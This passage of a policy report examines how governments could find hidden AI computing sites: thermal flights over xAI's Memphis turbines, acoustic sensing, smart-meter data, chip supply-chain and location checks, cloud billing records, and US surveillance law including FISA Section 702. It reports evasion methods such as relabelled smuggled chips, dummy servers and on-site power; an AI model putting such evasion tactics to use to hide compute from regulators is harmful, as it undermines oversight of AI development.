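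These sites use about 1/200 of the 10 MW below which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to become unreliable. They were easier to find because heat is unusual in an abandoned house and stolen power leaves a gap in the utility's accounts. A company that paid its bills and put the same number of AI chips in a working office would give investigators neither clue.

The number of mines the search missed is unknown. Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a deputy energy minister still put the losses at 700 million ringgit a year. Bloomberg also describes a mining operation that moved into a nearly empty shopping mall in early 2022 and was gone by early 2025, but only after a TikTok video of it went viral.

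### The flights over xAI's turbines

Near Memphis, everyone knew where the machines were. The dispute was about how many gas turbines xAI was running to power them.

The Southern Environmental Law Center arranged the first flight with SouthWings, an organisation of volunteer pilots. Photographs from that flight, taken in April 2025, showed the 35 turbines at Colossus. Days later, the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running. A turbine looks the same in an ordinary photograph whether it is on or off, so the group commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera later that month, according to its *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. A working turbine's exhaust is several hundred degrees hot, so running turbines stand out clearly from cold ones in thermal images. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* reports that the images showed heat from 33 of the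 35.

The images record one moment, after the mayor spoke, and do not show how many hours each turbine ran or how much it emitted. The group that commissioned them also opposes xAI in court. But the difference between 15 and 33 turbines is too large to attribute to a misread image, and the mayor's claim was at least badly out of date when the aircraft flew over.

The health department, which is the local regulator, did little with this evidence. In Floodlight's *A different set of rules*, a lawyer at the centre said that the group had hoped the department would step in, but that it never did. The department instead approved the permanent turbines in July.

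The dispute then moved across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had built another gas plant for its newer data centre, Colossus 2. On 15 January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clarified that turbines of this kind need permits. Nearly two weeks later Floodlight, a news organisation, flew a thermal drone over the site and found at least 15 turbines running without permits. DroneXL (2026) reports that the EPA referred questions about the plant's permits to state officials. Mississippi's environmental agency maintained that the turbines were portable equipment and therefore exempt under state law.

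The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over 27 turbines at Southaven, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*. The following month, it asked the court for an emergency order and accused the company of adding more turbines, as Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* reports. The flights had shown that the turbines were running, but the state did not accept that this was illegal.

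### Sound, vibration and digging

Cooling fans, compressors and transformers make noise and shake the ground. Acoustic sensors record the noise, and geophysical sensors record vibration or other physical effects of machinery and excavation. In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, his testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Falco (2026) calls acoustic sensing "underappreciated and highly revealing" because it can capture activity behind walls. He argues that it can distinguish idle equipment from working equipment and show when the pace of work changes. One of his examples is a propulsion test site, where the sound can reveal the type of engine. A data centre is much quieter, and its steady hum contains less information.

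Distance is the main problem for ground sensors. In open air, sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A cooling unit that measures 90 decibels at one metre would measure about 50 at 100 metres and 30 at a kilometre, roughly the level of a quiet night in the country. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat acoustic and geophysical sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion about a known place. They compared eight proposals for AI agreements, of which five include aerial surveillance but only one includes geophysical sensing.

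Scher and Thiergart suggest it for detecting underground construction. Overhead cameras are least useful there, though they can show entrances and excavated rock. South Korea's long search for North Korean tunnels under the border shows how difficult detection can be, even with a strong military reason to look and a rough idea of where the tunnels had to cross. South Korea has found four, the last in 1990, and a defector's information helped it find the third.

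There are few public figures on how well such sensors perform. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) calculates how far away a microphone could detect a hypothetical seabed data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The data centre's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. The calculation compares the strength of this hum with the background noise of the sea.

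| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Strength of the hum, one metre away | 127 to 147 dB |
| Weakest hum that the sensor could pick out | about 75 dB |
| Loss that the signal can bear on the way | 52 to 72 dB |
| Distance, if the loss is 15 × log₁₀(distance in metres) | about 3 to 60 km |
| Working estimate, allowing for losses at the seabed | 5 to 20 km |

Underwater decibels use a different reference level from those in air, so the two are not comparable. Teague and colleagues give the strength of the hum only to within 15 decibels. In their formula, an error of 15 decibels changes the distance tenfold, so 5 to 20 kilometres is a rough guide at best.

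Even a clear detection would not identify the source. Ships' generators, pumping stations and offshore wind farms hum at the same frequencies, and a single offshore wind turbine may be louder than the whole data centre. Teague and colleagues think an observer would probably need to send an underwater vehicle with sonar to image the seabed. A coastal state's territorial sea extends about 22 kilometres from its shore, so both the microphone and the vehicle would probably have to enter it.

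### When American officials need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and officials usually need a warrant to search private premises. Two Supreme Court cases, both decided 5–4, set out when looking at a building from outside counts as a search.

*Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986) began when the company refused the EPA a second inspection of its plant in Midland, Michigan. The agency hired a commercial photographer, who flew over the plant at heights between 370 and 3,660 metres. Enlarged prints could show wires about a centimetre thick. The Court held that taking the photographs was not a search. It considered the open areas of a large industrial plant more like a field than the garden of a home, and noted that the photographer used a standard mapping camera. It left open whether officials would need a warrant to use advanced equipment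 that the public could not generally obtain, such as satellites.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that using a thermal camera to scan a home was a search. Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis under lamps at his home in Oregon. One night in 1992 they scanned it from a parked car and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually hot. They used the scan, along with tips and electricity bills, to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants. Under the ruling, officials need a warrant when they use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in.

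Under *Dow Chemical*, officials could probably photograph a warehouse full of chips, with its cooling units and substation, from any height where they may lawfully fly. *Kyllo* concerned homes, which the Court distinguished from the industrial plant in *Dow Chemical*, so a court would probably also allow thermal imaging of the warehouse. This is less certain because the Supreme Court has not decided such a case. Officials would normally need a warrant to go inside without the owner's consent, as the Court held in 1967 in *See v. City of Seattle*, which also concerned a warehouse.

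A garage full of chips has much stronger protection from a thermal scan. If the garage is attached to a house, the case is almost the same as Kyllo's, with computers in place of lamps. A detached garage close to the house would probably also count as part of the home. Officials could still photograph the outside from lawful airspace, because the Court allowed police to look into a fenced back garden from an aeroplane in *California v. Ciraolo* (1986).

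The weak point of *Kyllo* is its limitation to devices "not in general public use". In 1992 a thermal camera was specialised equipment, but now anyone can buy one that plugs into a phone. A court could decide that *Kyllo* therefore no longer covers thermal cameras, or it could give more weight to the Supreme Court's concern for the home.

Long Lake Township in Michigan hired a drone operator to photograph a couple's land in a dispute over stored junk. In 2024 the state's supreme court let the township use the pictures in its civil case without deciding whether the flights had been an illegal search. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and those who act for it, so private groups such as those that flew over xAI's turbines need no warrant and can hand their images to a regulator. They still have to obey aviation and trespass law.

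### Permission to fly

American drone operators must normally keep the aircraft in sight and below 400 feet (about 120 metres), so most uses of a network need special permission. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules that would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight.

Other rules could close the airspace over particular sites. A 2016 law required the FAA to let owners of certain facilities apply for limits on drones overhead. It lists power plants, refineries, chemical works and amusement parks, and allows for other sites. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to propose the necessary rule promptly. Data centres are not on the list, but their owners have a case for adding them, given Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's sites. A ban that stopped an attacker's reconnaissance would also stop flights like Floodlight's. Texas already makes it an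 offence, with many exceptions, to photograph private property from a drone with the intent to conduct surveillance. A federal appeals court upheld that law in 2023 after journalists challenged it.

Abroad, the observer's own law matters less than the other state's sovereignty. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, every state has complete control of the airspace above its territory, and a foreign drone needs special authorisation to enter. States have enforced this by force, as when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. Satellites in orbit need no such permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the need for airspace access weakens aerial surveillance most against states, which are also the most likely to run large hidden facilities.

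An aircraft can observe a site at an angle from outside the border. A telescope with a 30-centimetre mirror, 30 kilometres from a building, could resolve details of about 1.2 metres in thermal infrared, according to the formula for a telescope's maximum resolution. That is about three times finer than the best commercial thermal satellite, but aircraft can only observe sites near a coast or border this way.

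States can also agree to allow surveillance flights. The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory at short notice. The permitted sensors included infrared cameras with a resolution of 50 centimetres. Similar flights under an AI agreement could produce thermal images about seven times finer than those from the best commercial satellite, but only while both sides remained in the agreement. The United States left Open Skies in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

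## What power companies, chip sellers and cloud firms know

The companies that supply a computing facility keep billing records that show how much electricity it used, how many chips its owner bought and who rents them. A camera outside the building cannot record these things. A government can require companies to report the records regularly, demand them for a single case through a court order, or ask companies to share them voluntarily. It cannot give orders to a utility in a rival state, so it can get that utility's records only with the state's consent or by stealing them.

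### A flat line on the meter

Engineers measure how steady a customer's power use is with the *load factor*, which is average power divided by peak power. An office that draws 1 MW for ten hours a day and 0.3 MW for the other fourteen has a load factor of 0.59. A computing site that stays between 0.9 and 1 MW has a load factor of about 0.95.

A monthly electricity bill shows how much energy a site used, but not when. A bill for 720 megawatt-hours could come from a steady load of 1 MW or from a workshop that draws 3 MW for eight hours a day. A smart meter that takes a reading every 15 minutes produces 2,880 readings in a 30-day month, enough to tell the two apart easily. Training can make a cluster's power swing within seconds, as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, but a 15-minute average smooths out these swings.

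The number of other customers with a similar load depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes, using Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates of the number of data centres worldwide.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Steady load | Other users with a similar load | Known data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses | 335 to 1,325 |
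| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hospitals, hotels, large supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Mid-sized businesses, of which the United States has millions | 10,000 to 30,000 |

An agency could check every steady load in a country by hand at 10 MW, but not at 100 kW. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining meter data with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. Combining them helps with a large site in a plain building, but much less with small sites, because by their estimates both methods fail at about the same size.

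Researchers without access to meters have to estimate consumption from capacity. The Harvard-led study of American data centres' carbon emissions estimated that 403 very large sites use 82 terawatt-hours a year. According to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*, the sites have an average capacity of 39.9 MW, and the researchers multiplied capacity by the hours in a year and by an assumed rate of use. At full power the sites would use 141 terawatt-hours a year, so the estimate implies a rate of about 58%. If the true rate were 80%, the sites would use 113 terawatt-hours.

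Utilities know more than outsiders about how much electricity data centres buy. Aldern reports in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* that the 142 Virginia sites in the study accounted for about 15% of the state's electricity sales, while Dominion Energy, the largest seller there, estimated that data centres bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold. The percentages have different bases, and the study left out sites it could not verify, but the gap still suggests how much an outsider can miss in the American state with the most data centres.

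### The government's attempts to count

No American agency collects these figures nationally. Aldern explains that utilities' reports to the federal government sort customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transport, so the reports don't distinguish data centres from shops and factories.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, first tried to fill part of this gap by surveying cryptocurrency miners. Federal agencies normally have to invite public comment before sending out a survey. In January 2024 the EIA used an emergency procedure instead, got approval from the White House budget office in two days, and told miners to report every month. The first answers were due on 23 February.

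A day before the deadline, a trade group called the Texas Blockchain Council sued together with Riot Platforms, which KERA News (2024) describes as the country's largest bitcoin miner. They argued that the survey would force them to reveal proprietary information and that the EIA had no lawful authority to collect it. A federal judge in Texas halted the survey the next day, and the EIA withdrew it three days later. In a settlement recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Notice of Agreement* (2024), the EIA promised to destroy every answer it had received, publish a new proposal and accept comments for 60 days. The government also paid $2,199.45 in legal costs.

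The miners won on procedure. The settlement left the EIA free to propose the same questions again through the ordinary process, and the court never gave a final ruling on whether the agency could ask them.

The agency moved more slowly with data centres. In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies: one in Texas, one in Washington state, and one covering Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies that ran data centres in those areas, and asked each to report on at least one. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) promised a second round in at least three more states by the end of September, and said it then planned to develop a mandatory national survey.

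The EIA published its proposal on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the new form, EIA-872, would go once a year to every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, enough for roughly 700 H100s. The agency expects 1,400 responses, each taking almost nine hours to prepare. The proposal does not specify whether operators would have to respond, despite what the EIA had told Warren. Comments remain open until 26 January 2027.

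Even a mandatory survey would be a poor tool for finding a hidden site. Each year's answers would describe the year before. The EIA would publish only totals, and it could not pass individual answers to an enforcement agency because the confidentiality law covering the survey restricts them to statistical use. An operator with something to hide might not reply. The survey would still be valuable because a reliable national total would let analysts test estimates such as the 82 terawatt-hours.

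Governments may learn more about individual sites through rules for grid operators. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that federal regulators have approved a proposal requiring utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. Utilities own the meters and have no reason to keep a customer's secret. But 50 MW is enough for about 50,000 H100-equivalents, five times the size below which satellite searches appear to become unreliable. The outlet also reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would make the EIA add computing sites to its regular survey of utilities.

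Data centre developers in Texas have been more willing to give information to the state's grid operator, ERCOT, than to let it be published. In 2026, on the governor's instructions, ERCOT sent more than 250 questions to the developers of over 400 data centre projects. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects answered. When ERCOT asked for permission to publish individual answers, only six had agreed by early December. ERCOT thought developers were worried about revealing exact locations, and offered to list each project's county instead of its coordinates. An outside analyst may therefore know far less about a data centre than state authorities do.

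### Meter readings from homes

Detailed meter readings also show how people live. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard a case against an Illinois city that owns its electricity utility. The utility recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes and kept the data for up to three years. Residents could have the meter's wireless transmitter switched off but could not avoid the readings. They argued that the city could work out when they slept, ate and went out, because each appliance draws power in its own pattern.

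The court held that collecting the readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment. It relied on *Kyllo*, the thermal camera case, and reasoned that the meters revealed at least as much about a home as the camera did. The city argued that people who share information with a company give up their claim to privacy. The court doubted that this applied, since people don't meaningfully volunteer for constant monitoring by having electricity at home.

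But the court also found the search reasonable, so the city didn't need a warrant. The utility's staff collected the readings to run the grid, and the city had promised not to give them to the police without a warrant or court order. The court warned that it might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave the police easier access.

For more than a decade, the utility in Sacramento, California, searched its customers' smart-meter data for signs of cannabis growing and passed the results to police, according to EFF, a digital rights group that represented the Asian American Liberation Network and two individuals in a case against the practice. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports more than 33,000 tips. The utility's analysts admitted that a large house, air conditioning or a heat pump could also explain high use.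 A state court found that the programme broke a California privacy law, and the Sacramento County Superior Court issued its *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) in January 2026.

The same search would have picked up small computing sites. In 2014 the utility treated 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month as suspicious, and one eight-chip H100 server running at its maximum uses about 7,300. A programme to find AI chips in houses would therefore produce the same mistakes as the search for cannabis, and in the United States it would face the same legal objections. Neither case gives a warehouse the same protection. *Naperville* relied on the special status of the home, and in 2011 another federal appeals court had allowed police to get ordinary meter readings from a utility without a warrant, even for a house.

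### Power made on site

A data centre with its own generators may draw little or no power from the grid, leaving the utility with no record of its true consumption. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a weakness of power monitoring for data centres of every size. They add that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power could make on-site generation normal, so a missing large electricity account would no longer look odd. The EIA's pilots included questions about on-site generation, but only the operator could answer them.

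If a data centre generates its own power from gas, the gas company has a record of its energy use that the electricity company lacks. At 35% efficiency, an assumed figure typical of simple gas turbines, a 100 MW plant burns about 640,000 cubic metres of gas a day, roughly as much as 120,000 average American homes. Turbines also need air-quality permits, and they give off the heat and exhaust that revealed xAI's plants near Memphis. Solar panels need no fuel, but enough of them to run a data centre would cover a large area visible to satellites. On-site power therefore mainly changes which company or sensor holds the evidence. That evidence is weaker for small sites, because a few small generators need little gas and attract little attention.

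### Who bought the chips

A chip seller's records begin before a data center has power, and they are unusually complete because so few companies can make AI accelerators. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, including those that Nvidia designs. It also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast stacked memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that obtained these firms' records could estimate how many accelerators were made each month, even if it knew nothing about the buyers.

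Epoch AI has tried to trace chips to their owners using public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it counted about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to an owning company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to trace many of these chips, and they use the number that might be left to estimate the largest possible hidden cluster.

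It is much easier to find out who owns chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the 78% with Epoch AI's early map of data centres, which covered only 15% of the chips. A company can spread hundreds of thousands of chips over dozens of sites, and a sales record usually gives the address of the buyer or the server manufacturer. The count also depends on what happened after the sale, since a buyer can resell chips or rent them out.

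Proposals for AI agreements rely heavily on this supply chain. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of where chips are and five include power monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest and would ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Two servers reach that limit, and together they cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw at most 20 kilowatts. No utility would notice that much power use, so the rule would depend on tracking each chip from the factory.

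Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such tracking works at any size, because inspectors can count chips as they leave the production line. As a last resort, governments could stop production. This argument is strong for new chips under an agreement that the manufacturing countries support. It does not cover the millions of chips already sold. To register those, governments would have to rely on declarations and old invoices.

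### Following chips after the sale

American export-control cases suggest that sales records can be unreliable when people want to falsify them. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, some of them to China. Prosecutors said that the participants had falsified shipping papers and that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China, and alleged that they had set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

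Nvidia's general counsel testified behind closed doors on 2 December 2026 to House members investigating how chips had reached China, according to a news summary published with 商傳媒's report. Nvidia denied deliberately selling controlled chips to customers likely to send them on.

Prosecutions show that smugglers have got past paperwork checks, at least for a time, but not how often, because successful schemes go uncharged. Investigators therefore want evidence that does not depend on the buyer. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers. A tracker can follow a suspicious delivery to a warehouse, but someone has to choose the shipment beforehand, and the device is of little use once the server is unpacked and the battery is dead.

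Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance is at most half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai, which is 3,800 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, so the practical limit is nearer 1,000 kilometres. Extra delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

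The test can confirm a chip's region but not its address. It works only if the secret key stays in the chip and the chip is switched on and connected. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location check on controlled chips before export. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. A voluntary check helps an honest owner detect theft, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it. Any rule for new exports would also not cover millions of older chips.

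### What a cloud provider sees

A company that wants computing power can rent chips from a *cloud provider* instead of buying them. The provider runs the machines, and customers use them over the internet. The chip seller's records then show only the provider, so a government needs the provider's records to identify the user.

A cloud provider knows the name on the account, how the customer pays and the internet addresses the customer logs in from. It records which chips the customer uses and for how long, because it charges for them, and it can see how much data goes in and out. It can often tell whether a thousand chips are working as one cluster or separately, because it runs the network between them.

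From this it can calculate the largest training run a customer could have carried out. At a third of peak speed, as in the earlier example, 10²⁶ operations take about 42 million H100-hours, or 20,000 chips for three months. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $84 million. Very few customers spend that much, so billing records alone would give a provider a short list.

A cloud provider normally does not see what a customer's job is. Customers install their own programs and encrypt their data, and contracts usually forbid the provider to look. Some newer chips, starting with Nvidia's H100, can encrypt data even while processing it, so the provider's engineers cannot read it. The provider sees more when a customer uses the provider's own training tools. Otherwise, 20,000 busy chips could be training a language model or modelling the climate, and the provider may know only what the customer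 has told it. It also does not see what the customer rents elsewhere, so a customer with accounts at three firms may have an unremarkable bill at each.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on a 2021 executive order, and the reporting rule on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting rule. By the middle of 2025 the department had not finalized the rest of the proposal.

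Export controls cover the shipment of a chip, but it is much less clear that they cover a customer in China who rents the same chip in Malaysia. Another proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control such rentals. The House of Representatives passed versions in September 2024 and January 2026, but a bill also needs the Senate's approval to become law. Enforcement would depend on whether providers know who their customers are. Checking identity papers can catch a false name but may not reveal who owns a newly registered company.

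### Comparing the records

The three kinds of record are strongest at different moments in a facility's life, and each is open to a different kind of falsification.

| Record | What it covers | Delay | How easy it is to falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Any site on the grid, though small ones do not stand out; misses power made on site | Minutes to a month for the utility; about a year for the EIA's proposed survey | Consumption is hard to falsify without tampering with the meter, as some Malaysian miners did; the stated purpose is easy to falsify |
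| Chip sales | Nearly all new chips at the factory; 78% of chips traced to an owner from public information | Often available months before a site opens | Hard at the factory, easier after each resale |
| Cloud accounts | Rented machines only; each provider sees its own customers | Almost none for the provider | Hours of use are hard to falsify because the provider measures them; identity is easier |

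An investigator can spot a false entry more easily by comparing records from two companies. Suppose a firm has bought 20,000 H100s, which need about 29 MW with their servers and network equipment, but its known sites use a total of 10 MW. The missing chips may be in storage, on order for an unfinished building, resold, or running at a site the firm has not declared. The investigator cannot tell which from the comparison alone, but now has a specific question to ask the firm.

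The method assumes that the companies keep their records independently of the firm under investigation. That is usually true within one country, but much less certain when the suspect is a foreign government, which can order its utility to hide an account or its cloud company to invent a customer. Koopmanschap and Barten do not settle how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing an agreement honestly at home. Records held in third countries, such as TSMC's, would be harder for either to alter. To get other records, an intelligence agency would have to recruit someone inside the company, break into its computers, or intercept or buy data about its communications.

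## Bulk access to communications and purchased data

A government that cannot order a foreign company to hand over its records can intercept the company's communications or buy data about them. Both methods usually collect more data than the agency wants. *Bulk data access* means obtaining large sets of records, most of them about people or machines under no suspicion, as when an agency collects the bills of all a cloud provider's customers and looks for the largest. A *targeted order* covers the records of one named customer, account or device, as when a court orders the provider to hand over the bills of one suspected chip smuggler.

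American officials define bulk collection more narrowly. Under a 2014 presidential directive, an agency collects in bulk only if it gathers data without using identifiers or search terms to select it. By that definition, a programme that collects the messages of 350,000 people is targeted because an analyst chose each of them, even though it also collects messages from everyone who wrote to them.

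### One suspect in a database about everyone

Targeted access is hardest to distinguish from bulk access when investigators search a database covering many people for one suspect. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police had camera footage but no name. They got a warrant that required Google to find every phone within 150 metres of the building in the hour around the robbery. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

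In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the police received records about only 19 people, but the records came from a store of phone locations that covered hundreds of millions of users. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment. The government had argued that two hours of someone's movements reveal little. The majority replied that a time limit gives little protection when officials can pick the hours they want from "an all-encompassing database".

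Who holds the database also matters. When a company holds it, a judge can review each request before the company answers, and the government never receives the other records. An agency that holds the database has bulk access even if each search is narrow, because it already has everyone's records and can search them again whenever its own rules allow.

### When a company's records are private

For decades, American law gave little protection to records that a company held. Under the *third-party doctrine*, people who voluntarily give information to a company can't expect it to stay private from the government. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to let police obtain, without a warrant, a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips (*United States v. Miller*, 1976) and the numbers dialled from a home telephone (*Smith v. Maryland*, 1979).

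*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. The police had obtained records of the phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, and these placed him near a series of robberies. The Court ruled 5–4 that getting seven days of this data was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed a great deal about his life and that he had not really chosen to share them, because a person can hardly live without a phone.

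Google's data was more precise. The masts had placed Carpenter within an area of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles, about 101 times a day. Google typically recorded a phone's position 720 times a day, to within about 20 metres. The *Chatrie* majority therefore thought the exception applied at least as strongly, even though users had to switch the feature on. The majority left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

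Google has since moved location data onto users' own phones and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that many other apps still collect locations, and argues that the ruling casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information in general. But in a 2025 decision that the lawyer William Fallon discusses, Pennsylvania's supreme court had held that people generally cannot expect privacy in unprotected Google search records.

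Most records about computing equipment resemble the bank records in *Miller* more than the phone locations in *Carpenter*. An invoice for 10,000 chips reveals almost nothing about anyone's private life, so American investigators can probably still get it without a warrant. The phone locations of the technicians who install the chips are more like the records in *Carpenter*. These rules do little to restrain a search for a hidden facility abroad, because the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners outside the United States.

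### Section 702 and the companies it covers

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008, let American agencies compel companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. It lapsed in June 2026, but surveillance under it continues for now.

Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence sent the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. The court reviewed the rules but did not approve individual targets. Under the rules, an analyst selects a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be outside the United States, and the agency gives a provider that person's email address or phone number. The provider must then hand over the matching communications. It can challenge the demand before the same court,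 which can hold it in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply.

A target can be a group as well as a person, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). A foreign chip dealer or data centre company could therefore qualify if its messages contained foreign intelligence. The most useful evidence would probably be emails about purchases and construction, or files the company stored with an American cloud provider. The court's approvals are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether agencies use the programme this way.

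Before 2024, the law covered telephone companies, email and cloud services, and other *communication* service providers with access to people's messages. A company that only housed other firms' servers could argue that the law did not cover it. One company resisted an order, and the surveillance court ruled in its favour in 2022. The *New York Times* later reported that the dispute concerned data centres.

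Congress closed this gap in April 2024. The new definition covers "any other service provider" with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or that may be used to do so. Hotels, homes, restaurants and some community facilities are exempt. A colocation company, which rents out space and power but does not read its tenants' data, now appears to be covered. The agencies could require it to help them collect a foreign target's messages from a server in its building.

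Critics objected that the wording could also cover a landlord or a repair firm. The Justice Department promised senators that it would apply the definition only to the kind of provider in the 2022 case, but a later administration could abandon that promise. A bill now in Congress, S. 3893, would narrow the definition again.

Even under the wide definition, Section 702 does not let the National Security Agency (NSA) inspect data centres. The NSA must still be collecting the communications of a foreigner abroad, and the provider must be under the jurisdiction of an American court. For a site in China with Chinese suppliers, the NSA would have to rely on interception outside the United States. Executive Order 12333 governs most of that work, and no court approves it.

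American agencies may also collect communications in bulk abroad, but a 2022 executive order limits them to six purposes, which include countering terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Checking a rival's compliance with an AI agreement is not on the list. But an agency might argue that a dangerous model poses a cyber threat, and the president can add purposes.

### A law that lapsed while the collection went on

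The 2024 law extended Section 702 for only two years, so Congress had to renew it in April 2026. Many members of both parties wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the data for Americans' messages. On 17 April the House rejected a five-year renewal with some changes, and 20 Republicans then helped block the unchanged 18-month renewal that President Trump wanted (Kim, 2026, *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*). Congress then extended Section 702 until 30 April.

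On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) describes the bill's safeguards: lawyers would approve the FBI's searches for Americans, agents would justify each search in writing, and deliberate misuse could bring up to five years in prison. The bill did not require a warrant. Republican leaders had also attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate would not accept. The next day Congress agreed on another extension, of 45 days.

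The House passed that stopgap by 261 votes to 111, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported, and the law expired the next day.

The collection continued because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire, which the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, says will happen in March 2027. When an earlier surveillance law lapsed in 2008, Yahoo refused to obey an order issued under it, but the court set a precedent by ruling that the order was still valid.

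If Congress does nothing before the orders expire, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target. They will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An independent chip dealer in Singapore might be neither, even if his emails showed where a thousand servers had gone.

In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

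### Targets, searches and mistakes

ODNI publishes yearly figures on the programme. In these figures, a "U.S. person" can be a citizen, a permanent resident or a company incorporated in the United States, so a search for an American cloud firm would appear in the middle rows.

| Figure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets (estimate) | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Search terms for U.S. persons used by the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center | 7,845 | 7,724 |
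| Search terms for U.S. persons used by the FBI | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Identities of U.S. persons that the NSA revealed at another agency's request | 12,873 | 24,487 |

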